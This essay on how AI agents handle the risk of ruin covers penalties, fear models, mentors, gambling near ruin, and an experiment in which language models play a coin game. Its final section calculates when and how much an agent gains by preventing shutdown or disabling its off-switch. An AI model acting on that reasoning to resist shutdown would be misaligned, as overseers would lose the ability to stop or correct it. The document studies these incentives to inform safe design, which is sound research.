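All three methods have so far worked only on fairly simple tasks. According to the tutorial, average-reward learning, which maximises reward per step over an unlimited future, does not solve the coin toss. It averages over runs before taking the long-term limit, so it still leads to staking everything.

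### Ergodic rewards and ergodic chains

Once an agent's policy is fixed, its movement from state to state forms a Markov chain. The chain is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other and does not move in a fixed cycle. Baumann and colleagues distinguish ergodic chains from ergodic rewards, which have the same average over time as over many runs. They prove that an ergodic chain gives ergodic rewards if the starting state is drawn from the chain's long-run distribution. The reverse need not hold, because a constant reward is ergodic on any chain.

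They also prove a weaker result that does not depend on the starting state. If the agent can end up in only one group of connected states, and there is no fixed cycle, the two averages agree in the long run. Neither theorem applies to the coin toss, because its rewards depend on the player's accumulated wealth. Including wealth in the state does not help, because wealth never settles into a stable distribution.

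The tutorial lists destruction among the causes of non-ergodic rewards, since a destroyed robot can't return to any other state. But the weaker theorem still covers a delivery robot that always takes the direct route, because that robot can only end up destroyed. As the crowd destroys more robots, the average reward across a large group falls to 0, and so does each robot's long-run average. The direct route looks better only if the comparison stops after one trip.

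### When patience is enough

A maximiser of expected total reward therefore avoids the crowd without needing an ergodic argument if it is patient enough, as the robot did once its discount factor reached about 0.9992. Average-reward learning fails in the coin toss but also gives the right answer here, because the safe route averages 4 points per step and the direct route averages 0.

A patient agent will still risk ruin if the rewards for surviving grow faster than the chance of survival shrinks. Suppose a bet doubles the stake with a probability of 60% and otherwise loses it. Staking everything multiplies average wealth by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 per round, so an agent that maximises average wealth stakes everything every time, however far ahead it looks. After 10 rounds, it has a 99.4% chance of having lost everything. The growth-optimal agent stakes 20% of its wealth each round, grows by about 2%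 per round and never reaches zero. The same calculation gives 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 for the robot's direct route, because a surviving robot earns no more per trip than before.

A fixed penalty for reaching zero would barely help with the doubling bet. If money were perfectly divisible, the agent could avoid the penalty by holding back a tiny amount each round, and it would still lose almost everything in nearly every run. The ergodic argument is most useful here because it gives a reason to avoid shrinking wealth as well as ruin itself.

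Ergodicity economics also gives a designer reason to ask whose average matters. An owner with a large fleet of delivery robots receives close to the average reward across robots. If a destroyed robot costs less than about 4,900 points to replace, the owner earns more per step by sending the fleet through the crowd. A robot that nobody will replace should take the safe route. This is a reason to give the single robot a long horizon, but it does not set a discount factor, and Baumann and colleagues leave the link between discounting and ergodicity open.

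The argument does not show whether a single small risk of ruin is worth taking. Suppose the robot takes the direct route once and the safe route ever after. It has a 99% chance of finishing ahead of a robot that always takes the safe route, and a 1% chance of earning nothing more. Neither option's chance of finishing ahead approaches 100% in the long run, so Peters and Adamou's criterion cannot rank them. Expected reward per step can rank them, because the single risky trip lowers it from 4 to 3.96.

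Long-run averages also can't rank the routes when every route carries some risk of destruction, because the averages are then all 0. Expected total reward without discounting would still rank them. If the safer route had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destruction per trip, it would be worth about 800,000 points, roughly 90 times as much as the direct one.

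## How can an agent learn to avoid a failure that happens only once?

An agent can use penalties, constraints and growth arguments to choose among its options once it knows how risky they are. If it doesn't know, it has to learn, and most algorithms learn from a penalty only after the agent has incurred it. If a crowd destroys a real delivery robot, the robot can't use the lesson on a later trip. It has to learn about the danger beforehand from another source, such as a simulator or a person who already knows about it.

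### Failures that a simulator can repeat

Resets let an agent learn about ruin by trial and error, but what it learns depends on how closely the simulated failures match the real ones. Suppose the robot has a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 5,000 for destruction, which is enough to keep it out of a crowd that destroys it on 1% of trips. If the simulated crowd destroys it on only 0.1% of trips, the expected loss per trip falls from about 54 points to about 5. The direct route still gains 47 points, so the robot learns to go through the crowd. In the real crowd, it lasts 100 trips on average.

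A better simulator would correct this error, but it cannot cover every situation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet real-world situations that its training did not contain.

Agents can also forget simulated failures. DQN, the algorithm that let the machine bearings fail, usually trains on a store of recent experience called a replay buffer. As the agent improves, it fails less often, and the old failures drop out of the buffer. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) point out in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that a large negative reward does not help by then, because the network no longer trains on it. The policy can then drift back towards the fatal mistake.

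In one experiment, a player on a hill earns more reward for standing higher but falls off if it goes too far. A DQN agent quickly learned to stay near the top, but gradually came to always move uphill and fell again. Replaying the falls more often did not solve the problem.

Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and the dangerous ones are stored permanently. The main algorithm then subtracts λF from its learning target, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalizes mistakes early, as Massiani and colleagues recommend, without requiring the designer to know where the viability kernel ends.

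If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in dangerous states, fear lowers the average reward per step by at most λε. With λ = 40, as on the hill, and ε = 0.1%, the reduction is at most 0.04.

On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. But the warning has to come early enough. In a task that required balancing a pole on a cart, a fear model that predicted failure up to 5 steps ahead often did so too late to save the pole, so the researchers extended the range to 20 steps. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent with a fear model scored more points but died about as often as the one without.

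The method was designed for agents that can fail repeatedly, and a single real robot could not supply its training data. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) also has the agent estimate fear by recalling earlier interactions.

### Survival as misleading evidence

Another problem is that an agent learning during its only life collects evidence that is biased towards safety. Martin and colleagues prove this for AIXI, an idealized agent whose model treats death as a state with zero reward. They compare the true, risky environment with a safe version, which keeps the relative probabilities of everything the agent could observe but scales them up so that none is left for death.

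Each time the agent survives a risk, its belief in the risky environment falls relative to its belief in the safe one (Theorem 10). Only the agent's death could reverse this shift, but the agent can't learn after it dies. Near misses don't help, because they would also occur in the safe environment.

For example, suppose the delivery robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the crowd destroys it on 1% of trips, or the crowd is harmless. The first is true.

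| Trips survived | Belief that the crowd is dangerous | Estimated risk per trip | Robots still intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% | 100% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.27% | 37% |
| 200 | 12% | 0.12% | 13% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.007% | 0.7% |

The true risk is 1% throughout. Every surviving robot has reasoned correctly from what it saw, but none has seen a failure, because the failure destroys any robot that experiences it.

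Theorem 11 shows that, in the limit of this process, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death falls to 0 along the sequence of actions it actually takes. The proof assumes that the true environment is computable and relies on AIXI's particular starting beliefs, which favor environments that short programs can describe. Theorem 10 needs only that the agent starts by giving both versions some probability. Theorem 10 matters more in practice, because no agent facing a constant 1% risk would live to reach the limit.

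The agent grows more confident only about risks it has taken. In an example by Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never collects misleading evidence about the cliff and can keep believing that a jump would kill it. The delivery robot behaves the same way if its penalty is 10,000 points. It does better by never entering the crowd if its initial risk estimate is 0.5%, and the estimate then stays there.

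A heavy penalty for ruin can protect an agent from false confidence if the agent suspects the danger before its first attempt. But the penalty also prevents the agent from finding out when a crowd is harmless.

### Exploring until something breaks

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the dilemma to a single choice called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing indicates which is which, so no learning rule can guarantee a good result.

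Many theoretical results avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. Others use a standard that compares the agent only with the best it could do from its present position. By that standard, an agent that has already caused irreversible ruin performs perfectly, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best still available to it. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show that even this lenient standard is dangerous by proving that an agent that meets it must keep trying everything.

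Suppose the agent has tried some sequence of actions 10 times, with poor results, and never tries it again. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen but gives the highest possible reward forever once the agent tries the sequence an 11th time. In that environment the agent would always fall short of the best available reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after any finite number of attempts.

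If something an agent tries always carries at least some fixed chance of destruction, trying it forever makes destruction certain. So with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or eventually loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer destroy itself. A weaker standard, which requires optimal behavior only on average over time, leads to nearly the same result.

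The theorem assumes that the agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, and that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning no way to approach the highest possible reward forever. The three best-known asymptotically optimal agents do not need the second assumption, because they explore enough to get into trouble anyway. The result does not cover agents that are willing to stop exploring, such as AIXI, which can decide that another experiment is not worth the risk.

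In an example by Cohen and colleagues, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can always get a reward of 0.5 per step. An alternative action gives a reward of 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that its reward will always be 0. Trying it on the first step raises the agent's value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875, on a scale where 1 is the highest reward at every step. If the agent tries again at step 100 and fails, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 the agent can get without it, so the agent never tries the action again, even though it may miss the higher reward.

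### When a small doubt is enough to stop the agent

A ruin penalty makes agents give up on unfamiliar actions much sooner. Suppose an agent assigns a 0.1% probability to an unfamiliar action being fatal. If the penalty is 10,000 points, the expected loss is 10 points, so the action's expected reward must be at least 10 points higher than that of the familiar alternative. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, leaving out the future rewards that the agent would also lose.

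| Doubt | Penalty of 1,000 | Penalty of 10,000 | Penalty of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |

With a penalty of a million, the robot would not make a one-off delivery by an unfamiliar route if it had even a 0.01% doubt about the route's safety, just as it would stay at the depot if it faced a known 0.01% risk.

A new route can become worth trying if the robot will use it repeatedly. If the robot is unsure whether the route is always fatal, one safe trip settles the question. A route that saves 5 points per trip would then outweigh the initial risk by the third trip. But one safe trip is little evidence against a small risk on every trip. The robot would need about 3,000 trips without an accident to be 95% confident that the risk was below 0.1% per trip, and it would be exposed to the risk throughout.

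An agent can freeze when it refuses an action because of a doubt and so never collects the evidence that could remove the doubt. A robot in a building it has never seen may have some doubt about every corridor, and staying at the entrance may be the only action it is sure is safe. A smaller penalty for ruin would get it moving, but would also make it accept more risk where the danger is real.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

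Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that avoids new kinds of failure even if nobody has defined or penalized them. The agent assigns a probability to each model in a set of possible models of the world. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, then chooses the policy whose worst result across those models is best.

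The proof starts from any event that has not yet happened, such as a particular catastrophe. It considers a model that matches the real world exactly until that event and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. Until the event happens, this doomsday model fits the evidence as well as the truth does, so survival doesn't count against it. In the theorems of Martin and colleagues, by contrast, survival favors the safe model over the true, risky one.

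If β is high enough, the doomsday model stays in the set, and any policy that would immediately cause the event has a worst-case value of 0. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β) divided by the doomsday model's initial probability. If that initial probability is 0.1%, the designer needs β = 0.99999 to lower the limit to 1%.

An agent with a penalty weighs a doubt against the possible gain. The pessimistic agent instead plans as if a fatal model could be true whenever that model is in its set, however small its probability, and ignores the model otherwise. Good events can also be unprecedented, so the robot would probably not be the first to use a new bridge, even a safe one.

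A purely pessimistic agent would often fail to act, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose an action for the agent. The agent defers to the mentor whenever every policy has a worst-case value of 0. It also defers, with some randomness, when the mentor seems likely to get much more reward than the pessimistic plan would. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to 0.

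The proof assumes that the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's policy, and that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum. The general version also requires far too much computation to run. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which planning for the worst possible outcome, however improbable, did more harm than good.

### Asking before acting

In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's 2024 paper, the agent relies on a mentor but doesn't need the computationally demanding calculation over world models. At each step, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. The probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is the product of the probabilities at each step, and the agent tries to bring its product as close as possible to the mentor's.

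Having a mentor is not enough to prevent catastrophe. If the agent asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps, there are environments in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would (Theorem 4.1). In the proof, Plaut and colleagues divide the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action. The agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another, so it has to guess in every section where it has not asked. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, and together these risks make a catastrophe almost certain.

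The positive result, Theorem 5.2, requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. It also requires "local generalization", which means that an action the mentor recommends in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one, with the extra risk growing at most in proportion to the distance between the two. The agent follows its best guess at the mentor's policy, but asks the mentor for help when the nearest situation in which the mentor recommended that action is too far away. As the run gets longer, both the total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approach 0.

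The 2025 follow-up extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with irreversible actions and no resets. Its Theorem 10 limits both the number of questions and the total reward lost relative to the mentor to roughly T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit for a million steps is about 32,000 questions if n = 1 and 530,000 if n = 10. With 10 dimensions, the limit does not fall to 1% of steps until the run is 10⁴⁴ steps long. (The actual number of questions could be much lower.)

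Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to measure perfectly how similar situations are, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has built one. They suggest an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

Asking the mentor can remove most of the expected loss from a small doubt. Suppose the new route would save the robot 5 points once, but the robot sees a 0.1% chance that the route is fatal, and the penalty for ruin is 10,000 points. Trying the route without asking loses about 5 points on average, so the robot should refuse. If asking deducts 1 point and the mentor can reliably tell whether the route is safe, asking first gains about 4 points on average. If the mentor mistakes one fatal route in ten for a safe one, a risk of about 0.01% remains, which lowers the gain to about 3 points.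 Asking isn't worthwhile if it deducts more points than the route could save, and it doesn't help if the robot must act before the answer arrives.

But a mentor who avoids a danger may not be able to recognize it. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may never carry out some dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet they might approve it if an agent proposed it. If the mentor can recognize such dangers, Cohen and colleagues prefer to let the mentor veto actions. Otherwise they recommend letting the mentor choose the action, as their agent, Mentee, does whenever it explores. Mentee is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so, and it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

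The agents in both papers by Plaut and colleagues also ask what the mentor would do, not whether a proposed action is safe. A delivery robot that learned this way would avoid a route that its mentor wrongly believed to be safe but never used. It would also miss the 5 points if the route was safe, because the mentor would keep sending it the old way.

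## When does the threat of ruin make an agent gamble?

A heavy penalty for ruin can make an agent so cautious that it refuses to act, but an agent already close to ruin can have good reason to gamble. It may gamble because it can't lose more than it has left, or because playing safe would ruin it anyway. A larger penalty can discourage an agent whose losses are capped, but it gives an agent that gambles to survive even more reason to do so.

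### A budget that can run out

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent with a budget. In each round the agent chooses an action whose reward raises or lowers the budget. The run ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the budget reaches zero. The budget can't go below zero, so a loss of 100 points takes only 10 from an agent that has 10 left.

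The agent knows the probabilities and maximises the total reward it actually receives. For an agent with budget b, each action is worth

average of max(−b, reward) + (probability of survival × average value of the remaining rounds)

The first term reflects the agent's limited liability, which means it does not bear losses beyond its remaining budget. This favors gambles with large possible losses, because the agent counts the whole gain but only part of the loss. The second term favors survival, because an agent that runs out of budget earns nothing in later rounds. The agent has no built-in preference for or against risk, so its attitude to risk comes entirely from the balance between these two terms.

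Limited liability matters most when someone else has to cover the rest of the loss. In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent manages a company's money. If the company goes bankrupt, the agent stops earning reward, but the people it worked for may still owe the debts.

### One answer left

The paper's main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If the budget runs out, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extreme, very detailed one. Suppose its budget is 10 and it has one round left.

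| Action | Possible rewards | True average | Average with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer has the highest true average, 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The cap limits the loss from a dissatisfied user to 10 points, which raises the moderate answer's average to 9 − 1 = 8. The extreme answer gains more because the cap removes 90 of the 100 points lost when it goes badly. Its average rises from 4.5 to 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, so the assistant chooses it.

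In the last round, the extreme answer remains the assistant's best choice at any budget below 50. At 50, a 5% chance of losing everything reduces the extreme answer's average by 2.5 points, to 7, and the two answers tie.

### How more rounds change the choice

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove several results about when each of the two terms dominates. With a large enough budget, the agent chooses the action with the highest true average, because no run of bad luck could use up the budget before the end. A budget equal to the largest possible gain or loss multiplied by the number of remaining rounds is always enough. The threat of ruin then no longer affects the agent's choices, so the agent isn't especially cautious.

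An agent with a small budget can prefer the action with the best possible gains, however severe its losses, when few rounds are left. When many rounds are left, it tends to choose the action most likely to keep it going. The paper's condition for this short-term caution compares the action's survival advantage with the immediate reward the agent gives up and with how much the agent's future value depends on its budget. As the number of remaining rounds grows, the last two usually become small relative to the total value of those rounds, so even a slight survival advantage can eventually decide the choice.

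In the assistant example, the best policy at low budgets stops using the extreme answer once the horizon passes a threshold between 100 and 200 rounds. A rough calculation shows why the threshold is so high. Suppose the budget is 11. A successful extreme answer raises it to 21 in one round, which is enough that one bad moderate answer can't end the conversation. Asking for more detail also raises the budget to 21, but takes ten rounds. The extreme answer therefore saves nine rounds, worth about 7 points each, or 63 in total. But it has a 5% chance of ending the conversation, an expected loss of about 35 points with 100 rounds left and about 70 with 200, so asking is the better choice only at the longer horizon.

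Even an assistant with 200 rounds won't always stay cautious. Suppose it builds its budget up to 31, then gives a moderate answer that goes badly and cuts the budget to 11 with about 150 rounds left. The expected loss from the 5% risk is now about 52 points, less than the 63 points that the extreme answer saves, so the assistant should gamble again.

The moderate answer is never the best choice at budgets of 20 or less, however many rounds remain. At those budgets it ends the conversation 10% of the time, compared with 5% for the extreme answer, and is less likely to satisfy the user. The assistant therefore switches between gambling and asking questions, although a moderate answer would usually serve the user better.

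A designer who cares about a longer future than the agent does could extend the agent's horizon. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra rounds needed to make the agent choose the safer action grows with the value the agent already expects from the run, and shrinks as that action's advantage in survival grows. If two actions carry almost the same risk of ending the run, the horizon must be very long.

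### A coin game for language models

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave a coin game to five language models. The player starts with $1. In each round, a silver coin pays $1 for certain, while a golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game ends if the player runs out of money.

The golden coin has an average payoff of zero, but with three rounds to play it is the better first choice. Starting with gold gives an average final sum of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. A player who loses the first flip is only $1 worse off, while one who wins has $11 and two rounds left. With ten rounds, choosing silver every time is best and guarantees $11.

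The researchers encouraged the models to think for as long as they needed. The three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) chose gold in the three-round game and silver in the ten-round game. The two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver in both games. The reasoning models also chose silver in the three-round game when the researchers told them to answer quickly.

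This suggests that the models gamble only if they work out that their losses are capped. But the researchers offer the test as an illustration and not as a statistical result, and the models' explanations are uneven. In the ten-round game, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro valued a final flip of the golden coin at zero for every budget. That ignores limited liability, so it reached the right answer through a faulty calculation. (How models behave when someone tells them they may be stopped is a separate question.)

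### Penalties the agent cannot pay

Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that once the penalty for leaving a user very dissatisfied exceeds the assistant's remaining budget, a designer can't discourage the extreme answer by raising the penalty further. With 10 points left, the assistant loses 10 whether the listed penalty is 100 or 1 million, and the extreme answer is still worth 9.

They recommend raising the reward for a different outcome. Asking for more detail always leads to a neutral user and the extreme answer never does, so a bonus of more than 8 points for a neutral user would make asking worth more than 9. They prove that a bonus of this kind can always rule out a bad outcome if some other action shares no outcomes with the action that causes it.

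The paper also concludes that no change to the rewards could rule out the very dissatisfied user if the assistant couldn't ask for more detail. That is too strong when one round is left. If the designer gave the assistant 1 point whenever the user was merely dissatisfied, the moderate answer would be worth 9.1, slightly more than the extreme one. Few designers would want to reward an assistant for dissatisfying users, but the example shows that the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

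The cap itself is also a choice. A court can't collect more from a bankrupt company than the company owns, but a designer can subtract any number from an agent's score. Suppose the designer keeps the cap on ordinary losses and adds a separate charge, paid in full, whenever the user ends the conversation. With a budget of 10 and one round left, the actions are worth:

| Charge for ending | Ask for more detail | Moderate answer | Extreme answer |
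|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 100 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 160 | 1 | −8 | 1 |
| 200 | 1 | −12 | −1 |

When the penalty for being cut off exceeds 160 points, the assistant stops gambling and asks for more detail. As with the earlier penalties, this threshold is the gain from the risky action divided by the risk (8 points / 5%). But no such penalty makes the moderate answer best, because that answer is more likely to end the conversation. The penalty encourages the assistant to avoid being cut off, but not necessarily to avoid harming the user.

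A penalty that applies only when a user is very dissatisfied works better. If the assistant bears the full penalty, anything above 20 points lowers the value of the extreme answer below 8 and makes the moderate answer the best choice. The designer could also remove the cap, so that the assistant bears the whole loss in every case. The values then return to 7 for the moderate answer and 4.5 for the extreme one.

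### Bold play

The mathematical problem of gambling to survive is much older. In the game of red and black, a gambler repeatedly bets at even money until they reach a target or go broke. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018) describes Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage's classic result that bold play gives the gambler the best chance of reaching the target when each bet is more likely to lose than to win. Bold play means always staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

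Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, gives a formula for comparing this with smaller bets. If p is the chance of winning a bet and q the chance of losing it, a gambler who always stakes the same amount reaches the target with probability

((q/p)ˣ − 1) / ((q/p)ᵃ − 1)

Here x is the starting sum and a is the target, both measured in stakes. The table applies the formula to a gambler who has 50 units and needs 100. The unfavorable odds, an 18/38 chance of winning, are those of a bet on red in American roulette.

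| Stake per bet | Chance of success, p = 18/38 | Chance of success, p = 20/38 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 37% | 63% |
| 25 | 45% | 55% |
| 50 | 47% | 53% |

At the losing odds, every unit staked loses about 5% on average, so the gambler does best by staking as little as possible in total. The bold gambler makes one bet of 50, while the gambler who bets one unit at a time makes about 940 bets on average and is almost always ruined. With favorable odds, the same reasoning supports small bets, because the advantage accumulates over a long series of bets.

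The gambler has reason to bet because keeping the 50 units counts as failure. Limited liability isn't the cause, since the gambler pays every loss in full and never stakes more than the money in hand. Suppose an agent values money at face value but pays a penalty if it ends with less than 100 units. A single bold bet loses 2.6 units on average and avoids the penalty 47% of the time, so the agent should bet if the penalty exceeds about 5.6 units. Raising the penalty strengthens the case for betting. If the penalty applied only to going broke, the agent would keep its 50 units.

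Schweinsberg proves that bold play can be suboptimal in an unfavorable game when the casino limits the size of each bet and the limit is an irrational fraction of the target. Suppose the limit is between a quarter and a third of the target, and the gambler has just under half of the target. After losing a bet at the limit, the gambler would need four wins in a row to reach the target. After losing a slightly smaller bet, the gambler would need only three. When each win is very unlikely, needing one fewer win after a loss outweighs the benefit of the larger bet.

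Chen et al. (2012) consider a gambler who has to reach a target that rises with inflation in order to survive. At losing odds, bold play remains optimal in even-stakes games but not with some other payoffs, even though a rising target would seem to make bold play more attractive.

### Hungry animals

Biologists have used a similar argument to explain why animals sometimes prefer uncertain food. Suppose one feeder always gives a bird 8 seeds, while another gives 4 or 12 with equal probability. A bird that needs 6 seeds to survive the night should choose the steady feeder, which guarantees survival. If it needs 10, it should choose the variable feeder, which gives it a 50% chance of surviving, because 8 seeds would not be enough.

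Under the energy-budget rule, an animal that is getting enough food should avoid risk, and one that is not should seek it. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* traces this line of research to an experiment by Caraco and colleagues on small birds called yellow-eyed juncos. The juncos chose between a steady feeder and a variable one that gave the same amount of food on average. They preferred the steady feeder when they were on a high energy budget and the variable one when they were on a low budget. David Stephens later formalised the rule.

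Later evidence has been much less favorable. According to *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings*, an extensive literature testing the rule gives it only weak support. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* reports a partial match, in which scarcity removed the rats' caution but didn't make them seek out risk. When the journey between food patches was short, the rats spent less time in patches with variable rewards than in standard ones. When the journey was long, which makes the environment poorer, they divided their time equally between the two.

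Some of the mismatch may come from applying the rule too simply. The ant paper describes a revision by Lim and colleagues, who argue that animals should become indifferent to risk again at both extremes of need. The seed example gives the same result, because a bird that needs 2 seeds survives with either feeder and one that needs 14 dies with either. An experiment on animals in either position would find no preference for or against risk, even if the animals were choosing perfectly.

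### Banks with little left to lose

Banks can face the same incentive as the assistant in its last round, and economists call the resulting behavior gambling for resurrection. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 98, so its owners' stake is worth 2. It can make a risky loan that gains 10 or loses 14 with equal probability. The loan loses 2 on average, but the owners end up with either 12 or nothing, an average of 6, up from 2. If the loan fails, creditors or the public insurer that protects depositors bear the other 12 of the loss.

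Much of the early evidence that distressed banks gamble came from the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Studies of later crises in Japan and Europe also found weak banks lending to failing borrowers. But Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020), in *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?*, found that distressed American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014 on average reduced both their borrowing relative to their own capital and the observable riskiness of their business. An earlier version, *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, reports that these banks slowed their lending, issued shares, cut dividends and lowered the interest they paid on deposits. They did so to a similar extent in both periods, although regulation had changed a great deal. Some individual banks may have gambled, but the average result is strong evidence against treating gambling as the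 normal response to distress.

Ben-David and colleagues list several forces that could offset the incentive to gamble, including regulation, managers' own interests and charter value. Charter value is what a bank's owners can expect to earn by staying in business, so it has the same effect as future rounds in the survival model. If charter value is V in the example, playing safe gives the owners 2 + V, while the risky loan gives them 6 + V/2. They should refuse the loan if V is greater than 8.

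This works only if the bank can keep its charter by playing safe. If a regulator will soon close the bank unless it raises more capital, playing safe leaves the owners with only 2. The risky loan is still worth 6 + V/2 if success would save the bank, so a higher charter value makes the gamble more attractive, just as a larger penalty does for the gambler who has to reach 100. Real banks can often raise capital in other ways, and the distressed banks in the study did so by issuing shares and cutting dividends.

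## Does a penalty on termination make an agent resist shutdown?

An agent can be shut down by order, as when a regulator closes a bank or a dispatcher switches off a delivery robot. An agent that expects to earn more by continuing has a reason to prevent this even without a penalty. A penalty for ruin alone doesn't strengthen that reason, but a penalty that covers shutdown does, and it can make an agent resist shutdown even when it expects to lose points by continuing.

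### What preventing a stop is worth

Suppose there is a probability q that someone stops the agent. If nobody does, its future is worth V. If someone does, it earns nothing more and incurs a termination penalty P. Leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − q)V − qP, and preventing the stop is worth V. By preventing it, the agent gains

q(V + P)

For the delivery robot on the safe route, with γ = 0.999, V is 4,038 points. If q is 1%, preventing the stop is worth about 40 points without a penalty and about 140 points with a penalty of 10,000 that also covers shutdown. If disabling the switch deducted 100 points, the robot would disable it only under that penalty. If the penalty covered only destruction, P would be 0 in this formula, and preventing the stop would still be worth about 40 points.

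| Discount factor | Future on the safe route (V) | Preventing a 1% stop, no penalty | Preventing it, penalty of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 439 | 4 | 104 |
| 0.999 | 4,038 | 40 | 140 |
| 0.9999 | 40,038 | 400 | 500 |

The penalty adds 100 points in every row, but it multiplies the short-sighted robot's incentive by about 24 and the far-sighted robot's by only 1.25. This is awkward for a designer, because only the short-sighted robot needs a penalty to keep it out of the crowd.

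Disabling the switch permanently is worth more to the robot than preventing one stop. Suppose that after each trip there is a 1% chance that the dispatcher switches the robot off for good. At γ = 0.999, this lowers the value of the robot's future from 4,038 points to about 2,700, so disabling the switch permanently is worth about 1,340 points. With the penalty of 10,000, disabling it is worth about 4,650 points.

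### When the future is worth less than nothing

If V is negative and P is small enough that V + P is also negative, the agent gains by causing the stop. For example, suppose the safe route closes and the robot has to keep making trips through the crowd, with a penalty of 10,000 points for destruction. Each trip earns an average of 89.1 points but carries an expected penalty of 100, so at γ = 0.999 the robot's future is worth about −549 points. If shutdown carries no penalty, the robot does best by getting itself switched off.

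If the same penalty applies to shutdown, V + P is about 9,450. The robot then has a strong reason to keep the dispatcher away from the switch, even though it is the robot that most needs to be stopped, since every trip loses points on average.

A penalty of exactly 549 would leave the robot with no reason to act either way. But V changes with the robot's situation, so a fixed penalty can balance it only in some states. (Designs that adjust the balance automatically are a separate question.)

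### A preference is enough

The formula assumes that the agent adds up rewards. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a more general result that assumes only that the agent has preferences. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. These options differ only in how likely someone is to press the button.

The theorem has six conditions. The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available. Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It thinks at least one step ahead. If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of getting the better one. Moving probability between two equally good prospects makes no difference to it. It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button.

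An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers to stay on, and to cause it if it prefers to shut down. In the proof, each action is a gamble between the same two outcomes, so the agent chooses whichever action makes its preferred outcome most likely. In the earlier notation, if prevention lowers the chance of a press from g to f, the agent gains (g − f)(V + P), so whether it gains depends only on the sign of V + P. If interfering has no other downside for the agent, even a slight preference is enough to make it interfere.

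Thornley assumes nothing about the rewards that produced the preference, and the theorem does not establish which outcome a given agent prefers. A termination penalty can make the agent prefer not to be stopped by making the stopped outcome worse.

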